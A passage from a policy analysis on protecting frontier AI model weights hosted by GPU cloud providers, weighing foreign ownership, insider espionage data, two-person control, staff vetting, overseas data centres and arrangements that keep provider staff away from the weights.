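The government may not have checked a GPU cloud's owners. CFIUS can review foreign purchases, but MineOne didn't notify it before buying the Wyoming site in 2022, and the committee began investigating after a tip from the public. The laws in the Congressional Research Service's July 2026 survey restrict Chinese telecoms equipment, certain chips and batteries, and some consulting contracts, but none requires a check on a data centre's owners simply because it holds a private lab's weights. The FOCI rules don't apply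 to such a host either, unless it wants access to classified information.

SmallGovCon's *Proposed Updates to DFARS Regarding Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* describes a draft Defense Department rule of May 2026. It would require contractors and subcontractors with defence contracts above $5 million to disclose their owners and address any FOCI, even on unclassified work. Most commercial services, probably including GPU rental, would be exempt unless the Department saw a risk to national security or sensitive data. The rule would not apply to a cloud that hosted a lab's models only for private customers.

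A lab therefore has to handle most of this through its contract. It can require the provider to name everyone who holds its votes, board seats or large amounts of its debt, tracing each holding back to individuals or governments. If the provider is foreign-owned, the lab can also require a separate operating company with independent directors and its own engineers, so that the parent can neither issue instructions nor supply the code. An owner from an allied country that accepted these terms would give up most of the power that makes ownership dangerous, and an owner's refusal would give the lab useful information.

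The same contract would give almost no protection against an owner that a hostile state could command. Damages would not recover stolen weights, and a state that wanted the weights badly would let its company pay. In that case, the lab needs to ensure that the owner cannot reach the weights, or use another provider.

The answers also go out of date. Nebius expects to issue more shares from time to time, and other GPU clouds need a lot of capital too, so a provider that passes a review in January may have a new large investor by June. Under the Defense Department's draft, a main contractor would have three business days to report a new foreign owner that brought it or a subcontractor under FOCI. A lab could ask for notice before such a deal closes, and for the right to erase its weights and leave. That right is useful only if the lab has already arranged spare capacity elsewhere to run its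 models.

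## Staff of many nationalities

A lab that is satisfied with a GPU cloud's owners still has to consider its staff. GPU clouds hire engineers from many countries. A state that can't give orders to the company may be able to recruit one of its technicians, and a technician with privileged access could be more useful than a seat on the board. Those who would disqualify such providers assume that foreign staff are easier to recruit and that nobody can reduce the risk enough.

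### How states obtain insiders

The best public record of how people become spies is Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), which covers 209 American citizens who committed espionage-related offences. Herbig wrote it for the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which does research for the Pentagon.

An intelligence service can recruit someone before they have access to anything sensitive. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Rita Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student. She then befriended and recruited another student, Ana Montes, who became the top official on Cuba at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years. A service could do the same with an engineering student who will later apply for a job at a GPU cloud.

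Recruiters often start by paying for something that looks harmless. Tai Shen Kuo, a Taiwan-born businessman in Louisiana who had become a US citizen, was passing information to a contact in Chinese intelligence. He asked his friend James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, to write opinion papers for an academic in Hong Kong, at $800 to $1,500 each. Fondren wrote 30 papers over 11 years. In that time he returned to government work and regained his Top Secret clearance, and some of the later papers contained classified information. Kuo also paid Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, and told him the information was going to Taiwan.

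Some spies are motivated by belief or personal attachment rather than money. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades because they believed in its revolution. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old defence contractor in Hawaii, gave classified information to a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student with whom he was having an affair.

A common worry about foreign staff is that a state could coerce them by threatening their relatives. Coercion was a main motive for five of the 68 people in Herbig's study who began spying before 1980, and for nobody who began later. Herbig attributes the change partly to the fall of the Iron Curtain, which had allowed communist governments to threaten the relatives of people living in the West. But the study includes only US citizens, and China can still threaten the parents of an engineer who grew up there. The Cold War cases may be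 a better guide to that engineer's position than the recent ones.

States also get insiders without looking for them. Of the 66 people who began spying after 1990 and whose route into it is known, 39 volunteered, most commonly by contacting a foreign embassy. An American technician who resents his employer could do the same.

### The senators' case against vetting

In January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked the US energy secretary in a letter to bar Chinese nationals from the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which are taking part in a federal AI programme called the Genesis Mission (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). About 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, received approval for access in the 2024 fiscal year.

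The senators gave three reasons why vetting would not be enough. The department's counterintelligence office can't keep up with the numbers. China hides people's links to the Communist Party, so checks will probably miss them. And the Chinese government can force scientists who don't work for it to hand over what they have learned.

Unlike the January letter, a June letter from Cotton and Senator Mike Lee, published by the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026), cites a Chinese law. They say this law, the National Intelligence Law, obliges every Chinese citizen to help the intelligence services wherever they live. The June letter also gives newer figures, including the number of Chinese nationals the laboratories employed in the 2025 fiscal year, about 2,100.

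The senators' point about numbers hardly applies to a GPU cloud, which might have a few dozen people in its most sensitive jobs. Their point about hidden links probably applies more strongly, since a company has fewer records to check than the government. But an intelligence service that can hide one person's links to China can also recruit someone who has no visible link.

Compulsion is the strongest of the three reasons. Vetting mostly looks for signs in a person's past, and an honest engineer with a clean record has none. If a security officer later visits his parents in Nanjing to force him to steal the weights, his employer's file on him won't show it. A rule that kept him out of the job would have prevented the theft, and it would be easy to apply and hard to evade.

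Nationality is a rough guide to which staff a state could pressure through their relatives. An American citizen with parents in Nanjing can face this pressure, but a rule against Chinese nationals would let her in. The same rule would exclude a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to Toronto, although he might still have obligations under Chinese law. A lab that is worried about this pressure can ask staff where their relatives live.

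The senators also wrote that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over" to the party, but they gave no figures on how many had done so. Their proposal has not become law. In *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), the Office of Senator Mike Lee blamed Democrats on the Senate energy committee for blocking a bill introduced in March 2025. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) reported in August on a House version, which would also cover Russian, Iranian, North Korean and Cuban nationals.

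### Who gets caught

The largest public count is in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours more open immigration. Nowrasteh identified 1,485 people who spied on the government or private organisations on American soil from 1990 to 2019, of whom 59.9% were foreign-born.

The annual chances in the table come from dividing the number of people from each place by the number of its identified spies. More than half of the cases involve illegal arms exports, so the last two columns leave those cases out.

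| Born in | Identified spies | Annual chance | Without arms-export cases | Annual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million |
| All other countries | 890 | 1 in 2.2 million | 374 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 | 121 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Iran | 84 | 1 in 120,000 | 60 | 1 in 168,000 |
| Taiwan | 41 | 1 in 517,000 | 27 | 1 in 785,000 |
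| Russia | 35 | 1 in 499,000 | 19 | 1 in 919,000 |
| India | 26 | 1 in 2.7 million | 14 | 1 in 5.1 million |

By these figures, foreign-born people were about six times as likely as native-born Americans to become identified spies, and people born in China about 32 times as likely. This is evidence for the view that origin matters, and it comes from an author who opposes a ban on Chinese immigration.

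This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because it uses "spy" broadly. Of the 815 people who broke the arms-export law, 281 were supplying buyers in Mexico, and those buyers were probably all criminals. Of the other 670 cases, 177 had no foreign beneficiary. Most of the people in those 177 cases stole trade secrets to make money in America, and a few were whistleblowers.

The population figures also distort the comparison. Nowrasteh adds short-term visitors to the foreign residents, which makes the foreign-born look safer than counting residents alone would. But the native-born total includes children and retired people, who have nothing worth stealing, and this makes the native-born look safer too. Nobody seems to have compared foreign-born and native-born engineers with similar access, which might show a smaller or larger gap.

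The number of spies caught from each country also depends on whom the authorities look for. Nowrasteh warns that a government under pressure to find Chinese spies will find more of them, and that prosecutors may ignore spies from friendly countries. He identified 17 Chinese-born spies from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. Amateurs also get caught more often than professionals, and he thinks China relies heavily on amateurs.

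Boing Boing's *Chinese-Americans are more likely to be charged with espionage* (2021) reports that the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, studied 190 economic espionage cases. Courts convicted 89% of the defendants with Western names and 74% of those with Asian names. This suggests that prosecutors brought weaker cases against people with Asian names.

For such bias to explain the whole gap, the authorities would have to be about 32 times as likely to catch a China-born spy as a native-born one, which seems implausible. The true ratio of spying rates between the two groups is probably well below 32 and well above one, but the data don't allow a much narrower estimate.

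The data suggest that banning one nationality would not stop all of that country's spying. Of the 276 people who spied for China, 65 were native-born Americans, and 99 were not ethnically Chinese, including 19 Taiwanese and five Indians. A rule against Chinese nationals would have let all of those people through. Ethnicity would be an even worse test, because US-born Americans of Chinese descent make up 1.1% of the population and 0.9% of native-born spies.

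Of the 67 US citizens in Herbig's data who began spying after 1990, 44 were born in the US and 23 were naturalised. Naturalised citizens' share of these spies, about a third, is several times their share of the population. Loyalty to another country or cause played a part for 17 of the 23 naturalised citizens and 13 of the 44 born in the US.

Even so, a rule that admitted only US citizens would have stopped none of these people, because they were all citizens. Nineteen of the 44 native-born spies had business or professional connections abroad, which a check on their conduct might have picked up. But Herbig has no comparison group of honest employees, so it isn't clear how well such connections predict spying.

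All these people were caught, and those who weren't may have been quite different. Nowrasteh's count also stops in 2019, before AI model weights were a major target for spies. His rates are for whole populations, so they don't apply to a technician whom a foreign service has singled out. The odds for that technician must be far higher, whatever their origin.

### Fifty people with privileged access

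An example with invented numbers helps to compare the remedies. Suppose 50 people at a provider have privileged access, and 15 of them have ties that make them easier for a hostile state to compromise. Over the time the provider holds a model, the state has a 0.3% chance of compromising each of those 15 people and a 0.1% chance of compromising each of the other 35.

If the recruitments are independent, the chance that nobody is compromised is 0.999³⁵ × 0.997¹⁵, or 92.3%, so the chance that at least one person is compromised is 7.7%. Replacing the 15 with people who carry the lower risk would still leave a 4.9% chance, because much of the original risk comes from the other 35.

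If the lab keeps all 50 staff but requires two-person control, stealing the weights takes two colluding insiders. The chance that at least two of the 50 are compromised is 0.3%. On these numbers, two-person control reduces the risk of theft far more than changing the staff would.

But recruitments aren't independent of each other. Velazquez recruited Montes, and Kuo had at least two sources. Friends or relatives brought in 11 of the 27 recruits in Herbig's post-1990 group. An insider at a data centre knows which colleagues are in debt or angry with the company, and can introduce them to his handler. A state that knows about the two-person rule may also try to place two people from the start.

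Suppose a state with exactly one insider has a 20% chance of getting a second. The risk under two-person control then rises from 0.3% to 1.8%. The table compares this with the other options, including a smaller team with the same mix of people.

| Arrangement | Chance that the state has the insiders it needs |
|---|---|
| 50 people, one can act alone | 7.7% |
| 50 people, the 15 replaced, one can act alone | 4.9% |
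| 10 people in the same proportions, one can act alone | 1.6% |
| 50 people, two needed, independent recruitment | 0.3% |
| 50 people, two needed, 20% chance that one leads to a second | 1.8% |
| 50 people, the 15 replaced, two needed, 20% chance that one leads to a second | 1.1% |

Two-person control is still better than replacing the 15, unless the chance of getting a second insider exceeds about 62%. An intelligence service pursuing one of its top targets might well reach that, since an SL5 attacker would go after a second insider if it needed one.

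The result also depends on how much riskier the 15 are. If their risk were 30 times that of their colleagues, close to Nowrasteh's raw figure for people born in China, the chance of at least one insider would be 39%. Two-person control would still leave an 8.3% risk even with independent recruitment, which is higher than the risk from replacing the 15 and letting people work alone. The two remedies are equally effective when the 15 are about 20 times as risky as the rest.

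Origin can matter a great deal if a provider has many privileged staff with close ties to one hostile state. Most multinational teams aren't like that. Fifteen engineers from Poland, Brazil and India would probably be nowhere near 20 times as risky as their American colleagues. A provider that did have 15 privileged staff with close ties to a hostile state could give them other work, which would cost much less than losing the contract.

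Cutting the number of people with access helps in every version of the example. A team of ten with the same mix of nationalities is safer than a team of 50 without the 15, and the provider can make that cut without judging anyone's loyalty.

### What two-person control has to cover

Two-person control helps only if every harmful action needs two people. Thiergart and colleagues want at least two authorised people present at all times in the protected areas, and two people to approve critical operations on the models or on the keys that protect them. They suggest enforcing the approvals with cryptography, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone.

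A second person watching a technician may not understand the work. An escort may see a visiting engineer replace a cable without knowing that the new one contains a hidden chip. The second person needs enough training to recognise a wrong part or command, and enough time to check it. Two tired colleagues on a night shift may also start approving each other's work out of politeness.

The lab should decide which two people carry out each operation. NIST recommends that organisations consider rotating these duties to make collusion harder. If the lab picked two people at random from a team of 50 each time, a particular pair of accomplices would be chosen once in 1,225 operations on average. If staff could swap shifts, the accomplices could arrange to work together in a single evening. Ideally, the lab would also supply one of the two people, since a state would then have to recruit in two companies.

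### Vetting by conduct

Two-person control works best when few of the staff are compromised, so a lab still needs to vet them. It can judge them by what each person does and whom they deal with, rather than by nationality. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends this for AI labs and describes US government rules that labs could borrow. A lab could ask its GPU cloud to follow the same rules.

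Under section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern exports of military technology, nationality alone doesn't bar a person from access. A company can instead rely on a clearance from its host government, or screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

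SEAD-4, the guidelines US officials use to decide on security clearances, covers foreign influence, preference for another country and financial vulnerability, among other things. Just Security suggests matching the depth of the check to the job. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with official lists, while the few who can move raw weights would face a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

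Some of Herbig's cases show how these tests might work. The contacts test would probably have flagged Kuo, who had an office in Beijing, although he was an American citizen. It would probably have missed Bergersen, whose contact was a Louisiana businessman, but a check on his finances might have raised questions because he gambled heavily. Bishop had a duty to report foreign contacts, but he hid his affair by changing his lover's name to a man's on the form.

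A test based on foreign contacts can also turn into a nationality test. Most people who grew up in China still talk to relatives there, so a lab that rejected everyone in continuing contact with Chinese nationals would in effect ban most people from China. The lab could sensibly treat an engineer's paid consultancy in Shenzhen as worse than his weekly call to his mother. But the call still matters, because it shows that the state has somebody to threaten. A lab might reasonably keep an engineer with close family under a hostile government away from the weights and employ him elsewhere in the company. It should make clear that he has done nothing wrong.

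Thiergart and colleagues also base their five vetting tiers on access. These sensitivity levels run from ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custody of the weights at SenL-5, and the controls increase with the level.

- Employees at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- SenL-4 adds notice of travel.
- SenL-5 adds restrictions after the person leaves the company.
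- Screening recurs every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, with closer monitoring of people at the higher levels.

Repeat checks matter because people change. About half of the spies in Herbig's recent group were 40 or older when they began spying. An engineer who passes at 28 may be divorced, in debt and angry with his manager at 45. At a GPU cloud, the levels would mean light checks for a salesman, and either SenL-5 or an escort for the technician who services the machines.

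US export law still restricts access by nationality in some cases. If the government controls a technology, releasing it to a foreign person inside the US counts as an export to that person's country. "Foreign person" broadly means someone who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. The employer may need a licence for each such employee, and must then keep the employee away from the controlled work until it has the licence. For technical data under ITAR, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly applied such controls to two Anthropic models. If it did the same to weights on a GPU cloud, a foreign technician could lose his job even if his conduct was good.

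### Why private vetting is weak

A company can't search intelligence files or see whether a candidate's old classmate works for a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues stress two-person control in particular because private vetting is "inherently limited".

Government vetting fails too. Of the 67 recent spies Herbig counted, 37 held a security clearance when they began, although that is partly because people with clearances have secrets to sell. A clearance is probably better than a private check, but two-person control is still necessary.

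California law makes private background checks harder. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and offer the candidate a copy of the report. Just Security cites Senate Judiciary Committee testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He said these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate. A candidate who is a spy would learn from the report what the company knows.

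National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 offers help with vetting, which could provide a way around this. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the California rules for a few sensitive jobs.

So far the government has only promised this help, and only to AI companies. A GPU cloud that rents machines to an AI lab may not qualify, even though its technicians work closer to the weights than most of the lab's own employees. A lab that wants those technicians vetted should ask the government to include its cloud provider in any partnership. Until the government agrees, the lab should assume that its checks will miss a well-prepared agent and limit how many people have access.

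## Overseas offices and data centres

A GPU cloud may open a data centre abroad to be near customers or cheap power, an engineering office to employ people who won't move, or a sales office to find customers. These sites expose a lab's weights in very different ways, so for each one the lab should ask whether the weights are there, whether people there can reach weights held elsewhere, and whether the local government can compel the company or its staff.

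| Site | Are the weights there? | Can people there reach weights elsewhere? | What can the host state do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering office in London | No | Yes, if they administer servers remotely | Give orders to the company and its staff |
| Sales office in Shanghai | No | Only if its network leads to support tools | Give the same orders to staff who may not dare refuse |
| Data centre in Abu Dhabi | Yes, if the lab runs its model there | Yes, if it shares a management network with other sites | Give orders, and enter the building |

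### What a government can order

Governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations, according to *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings. An order to disclose data helps a government only if the company can read the data. An order to alter operations could be worse, because a government might make a provider install a firmware update or give an official a technician's badge, and forbid it to tell the customer.

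People who make this argument usually cite the Russian law at issue in the Kaspersky case and China's National Intelligence Law. If Senators Cotton and Lee are right about the Chinese law's reach, the law applies to a Chinese engineer in Toronto as well as one in Shanghai.

China can enforce the duty much more easily in Shanghai than in Toronto. Police in Shanghai can detain an employee, search the office and shut down the business. China can put only indirect pressure on the Chinese engineer in Toronto, such as by threatening his relatives.

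The location of the company's headquarters matters for the same reason. If it is in Moscow, Russia can order the managers to use any system the company runs, anywhere in the world. If the company has only a branch there, Russia can punish the branch and hope that headquarters gives in.

Allies have such powers too. The Brookings researchers note that even close allies have legal and intelligence frameworks that don't always fit US interests. A lab in Paris has to think about American law in the same way. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Carnegie Endowment) that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect intelligence from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. Providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they have the technical ability to do so.

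Tan thinks this law might let US agencies learn about Chinese AI developers who rent American machines. Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil. A French lab that rents from Amazon is also a foreign customer outside the US. Tan doesn't claim that the US government has ever used the law to take a customer's weights, and it may have no interest in a French lab's weights. But if any exposure to a foreign government's orders disqualified a provider, the French lab would have to reject Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

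### An engineering office in London

Engineers in London might write the provider's software, or they might log in to its servers to provide support overnight in the US. The support work is riskier because it gives people privileged access to the servers from an ordinary office thousands of miles away. Microsoft, for instance, has used engineers in China to support American government customers.

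The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues would forbid this kind of access to systems that hold protected weights. It divides buildings into Red Zones and Black Zones, and a Black Zone has no network path to protected information. Any computer with such a path must be in a Red Zone, which must follow the applicable parts of Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence.

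- The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them.
- Shielding stops radio signals from leaking out, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.
- People enter through two interlocking doors, which stop an intruder from following a member of staff inside.
- The draft's escort and two-person rules apply inside.
- The protected network has no connection to any outside network.

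An administrator who logs in from an open-plan office in Virginia or a home in Ohio violates these rules just as one in London does. To meet the draft standard, a provider would have to end ordinary remote administration in the United States as well as abroad, so closing its London office would not be enough.

The provider could instead build a Red Zone in London. The draft allows the protected network to span several sites, including remote offices, and gives San Francisco as an example. Traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. These rules don't exclude an office in a foreign city that meets them all.

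However, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in series. If none can, a link between San Francisco and Virginia would be vulnerable too. They also leave open how to screen staff at international offices, a question that would need an answer for the London office.

The US government lets some foreign officials into its own secure rooms. A memorandum amending the government's building specifications, *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, gives guidance on placing "Second Party" officers, who come from close partner governments, in American facilities under authorised agreements. Foreign nationality is therefore not an absolute bar even there, though no such agreement covers a company's engineers in London.

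Most providers would probably find it cheaper to hire a night shift in the US and let the London team write software. The draft bans interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave and requires all code to pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs there. If Britain ordered a London engineer to plant a weakness, it would have to get past the testers. They might well miss it, but they might also miss one planted by a bribed engineer in Virginia.

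### A sales office in Shanghai

China is a much more likely attacker than Britain, but the Shanghai office may be easier to make safe. A salesman there has no reason to log in to the servers, and in a network built to the SL5 draft he couldn't do so from his desk. If a Chinese security officer forced him to cooperate, he could hand over customer names, contract terms and perhaps the names of the engineers who run a particular cluster. The engineers' names would help a recruiter decide whom to approach.

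An overseas office poses a greater risk at a provider below SL5, where support staff log in remotely. A salesman in the office could send a colleague an infected file, and an attacker could then use the colleague's computer to reach the support tools. The provider can reduce this risk by giving the office its own network and accounts and withholding engineers' names from its staff.

Beijing could also use the office to put pressure on headquarters. It might arrest an employee or threaten the provider's Chinese revenue, then ask for a favour. An office with five salesmen and a few small contracts would give it little to threaten. But a provider that earned a quarter of its income in China would be seriously vulnerable, even if it closed the office and sold to Chinese customers from Singapore.

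A lab could require the provider to leave the country, as Nebius says it has left Russia. That would be reasonable if the office is small, because closing it would cost the provider less than losing the lab as a customer. Once closed, the office would no longer be a reason to reject the provider.

### A data centre in the Gulf

If the lab runs its model in an Abu Dhabi data centre, the weights are on site, where technicians have physical access to the machines. Brookings researchers are studying this kind of case in a nine-month project with funding from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Their August 2026 paper sets out the project's questions and doesn't estimate how likely any attack is. They expect the risks to vary with a site's location, its owner and operator, the work it does, and the host country's laws, stability and alignment with the US. They don't think foreign hosting is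 necessarily unacceptable, and want to establish which work can be done where and on what terms.

Location and ownership need separate attention because a site can be foreign in one respect and American in the other. Core42, the cloud division of the Emirati AI company G42, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). The United Arab Emirates might influence Core42's managers, but it can't send police to New York. It could send police to a Microsoft data centre in Abu Dhabi, though it couldn't appoint the managers there.

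A G42 data centre in Abu Dhabi is an extreme case of the common-cause problem, because the person who can direct the provider also has great influence over the local security services. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. He would hardly need a compulsion law to give G42 an order.

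The Brookings researchers note that training can happen almost anywhere, while a model answers users faster if it runs near them. A lab might therefore train at home and serve customers from the Gulf. But a data centre needs a complete copy of the weights to answer queries, so this arrangement sends the finished model abroad. The lab could limit what an attacker can steal there by running only older or smaller models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, however, has said the Gulf campus could connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models.

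A service that answers the public's queries could not run on an SL5 network, whether its data centre is in Virginia or overseas, because the SL5 draft forbids external connections. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab that uses its best model internally, mainly for AI research.

### Seizure and covert entry

A host government can openly seize the machines. Police or soldiers could occupy the building, keep the power on and question the engineers. They would then have running chips with the weights in memory, and as much time as they wanted to try to extract them. The lab would know at once and could cut off the site, but it couldn't get the weights back. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that detect tampering and perhaps erase sensitive data. Such chips would help, but they aren't on sale.

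A government that seized an American company's data centre would also seriously damage its relations with the United States. The UAE depends on American chips, so it would probably do this only in a crisis.

Covert entry would have much smaller consequences for the host government. The draft requires guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes where protected material is accessible, or within 15 minutes where it is in approved containers. In Abu Dhabi the guards may work for a local firm, and a government official could tell that firm to ignore an alarm for an hour. The official might also tell the local staff who check the logs in the morning to ignore it. A lab can make this harder by sending its own guards and streaming the alarm and camera records to another country.

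The government may also have had access to the building before the lab arrived. The US specifications for secure rooms include rules on buying, transporting and storing building materials, which make it harder to hide a device in a wall. A provider that rents a finished hall from a local developer would struggle to show that nobody had hidden one.

War can also expose weights to theft, because repair crews and salvage firms need to enter a damaged data centre in a hurry, and a spy could go in with them. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In September, Amazon said that it couldn't restore data held only in one of its UAE zones. A lab that keeps copies of its weights elsewhere can survive such a loss.

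According to Reuters, the UAE is now likely to spread its planned campus across several sites, and it is considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 says the work is going as planned. Spreading out the campus would make it harder to destroy, but each site would need its own guards and vetted technicians. The SL5 draft would also complicate this plan because it confines each Weight Enclave to one facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves, so large transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives.

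### The security terms on the Gulf campuses

The US decides who may buy its most advanced chips, so it could make good security a condition of sale. In 2024 the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE on strict terms, including that G42 cut ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* from the Center for European Policy Analysis, a US think tank.

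The US and UAE governments announced the current campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned five-gigawatt site, with G42 leading a consortium of US partners. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for US chips. Later that year, the Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, on condition that both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends making those requirements public.

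In July 2026 the Department relaxed the controls on the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the rule published in the Federal Register, lets the Emirati government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies receive the most advanced chips there without a licence. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the eight. The rule sets no terms for guarding model weights, such as who may enter a data centre or how to vet its staff. The Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but the officer's main concern is to stop the diversion of American goods.

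Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, considered it unclear what the US had received in the bargain. The 2025 requirements presumably still cover chips sold under the old licences, but G42 no longer needs a licence for new ones. Humain does need a licence, which the US can revoke.

The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or apply for new approval. The rule doesn't define a US company, and export control experts don't know what would qualify, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake or put its sensitive business under a separate board. A separate board would resemble the arrangements the Pentagon accepts from foreign-owned contractors and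 could weaken Sheikh Tahnoun's control. But the Emirati police could still reach G42's data halls in Abu Dhabi.

Another Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the rule keeps the exemption for approved companies in the UAE and requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), adds that five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, now face licence requirements because of the risk that chips will end up elsewhere.

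The November rule also repealed a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. The repeal removed an export control on the weights of the most advanced models and a scheme for approving data centres in advance. The published US terms for the Gulf now mostly concern who receives the chips and who rents them. Unpublished terms may also cover the weights, but a lab that hasn't seen them should write its own security requirements into its contract.

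### Whether a site abroad could be accredited

The SL5 draft lets a company's own security officer approve its sites. The facility rules don't mention the country a site is in, so as written, the officer could approve a data hall in Abu Dhabi. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification gives real assurance compared with government accreditation.

Foreign ties matter more at overseas sites. The security officer has to be confident that nobody enters without authorisation and that two trusted people are always present. If the local police can break down the door and arrest both people, the officer can be confident of this only as long as the local government leaves the site alone.

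American police can force their way into a data centre in Virginia too. Most American labs can tolerate this because the US government isn't the attacker they are trying to stop. The same reasoning could extend to Britain. The UAE is a harder case, because it is a US defence partner but wants to become an AI power itself, and some of its state funds still invest in China. A lab would be trusting it not to take the weights and to keep China from getting them.

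US government practice suggests that a foreign location doesn't automatically disqualify a facility. The government's specifications for secure rooms provide for sites abroad, including those outside an ambassador's authority. But diplomatic law protects an embassy from entry by the host country's police, and a GPU cloud normally has only a lease, which doesn't give it that protection.

A treaty could give a data centre similar protection. Estonia has kept copies of its main government databases in a Luxembourg data centre since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval. The US could seek the same terms for American labs' data halls in the Gulf. Jesse Marks, a consultant EnterpriseAM interviewed, calls it "a big ask" for a country to allow sensitive work it can't see on its territory. An agreement would do little to deter covert entry, since a government that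 broke in secretly would expect not to be caught.

An office or data centre in a close ally, with such an agreement and American guards, might pass. A security officer could hardly justify approving a G42-run site in Abu Dhabi for SL5, given Sheikh Tahnoun's two roles. An American-run site there would be a closer call, but it probably should not hold a lab's best model.

A customer could reject a provider's poorly secured site in Abu Dhabi and still use its well-secured site in Texas, as long as the Abu Dhabi staff have no logins, keys or firmware tools that work in Texas. If the two sites share a management network, a technician in Abu Dhabi acting on an Emirati government order could reach weights stored in Texas.

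## Keeping model weights out of the provider's reach

A lab that is unsure about its provider's owners, engineers or foreign offices can try to prevent anyone at the provider from reading or copying the weights. A state that controlled someone there would then gain much less. This is the best argument against disqualification because the lab doesn't have to judge anyone's loyalty. It protects against an indebted American technician as well as a foreign owner under orders.

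In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, makes a similar argument about the labs themselves, saying that American labs don't have time to switch to an all-citizen staff or move their supply chain to the US, so they need controls that compensate. The same reasoning could apply to a host's technicians, but only if the controls work, and some of them don't exist yet.

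### Three ways to divide the work

How much the provider can reach depends first on which jobs the lab leaves to it.

| Arrangement | What the provider handles | What its staff can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider runs the whole stack | Hardware, operating systems, storage and often the encryption keys | Read weights in memory, duplicate or reconfigure machines, change who may decrypt the files |
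| The provider supplies bare machines and repairs them | Building, hardware, firmware and the management network | Alter firmware or parts, restart and reinstall machines remotely, take away failed drives |
| The lab runs its own locked area in the provider's building | Building, power, cooling, and perhaps buying the machines | Tamper with machines before handover, cut the power, break in |

Under the first arrangement, the lab relies on the provider's honesty and internal rules. An owner who can change those rules can undo the protection, which is the common-cause problem again.

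On bare-metal machines, the lab installs its own operating system, so the provider's support engineers have no logins. But the provider still controls the firmware and can send someone to open the case.

A locked area also removes the provider's routine access, because the lab's own people do the repairs or escort whoever does. Under the SL5 draft, two cleared people must always be present, which takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time jobs per site before allowing for leave. That costs little compared with a large cluster, but the repairs would need many more people.

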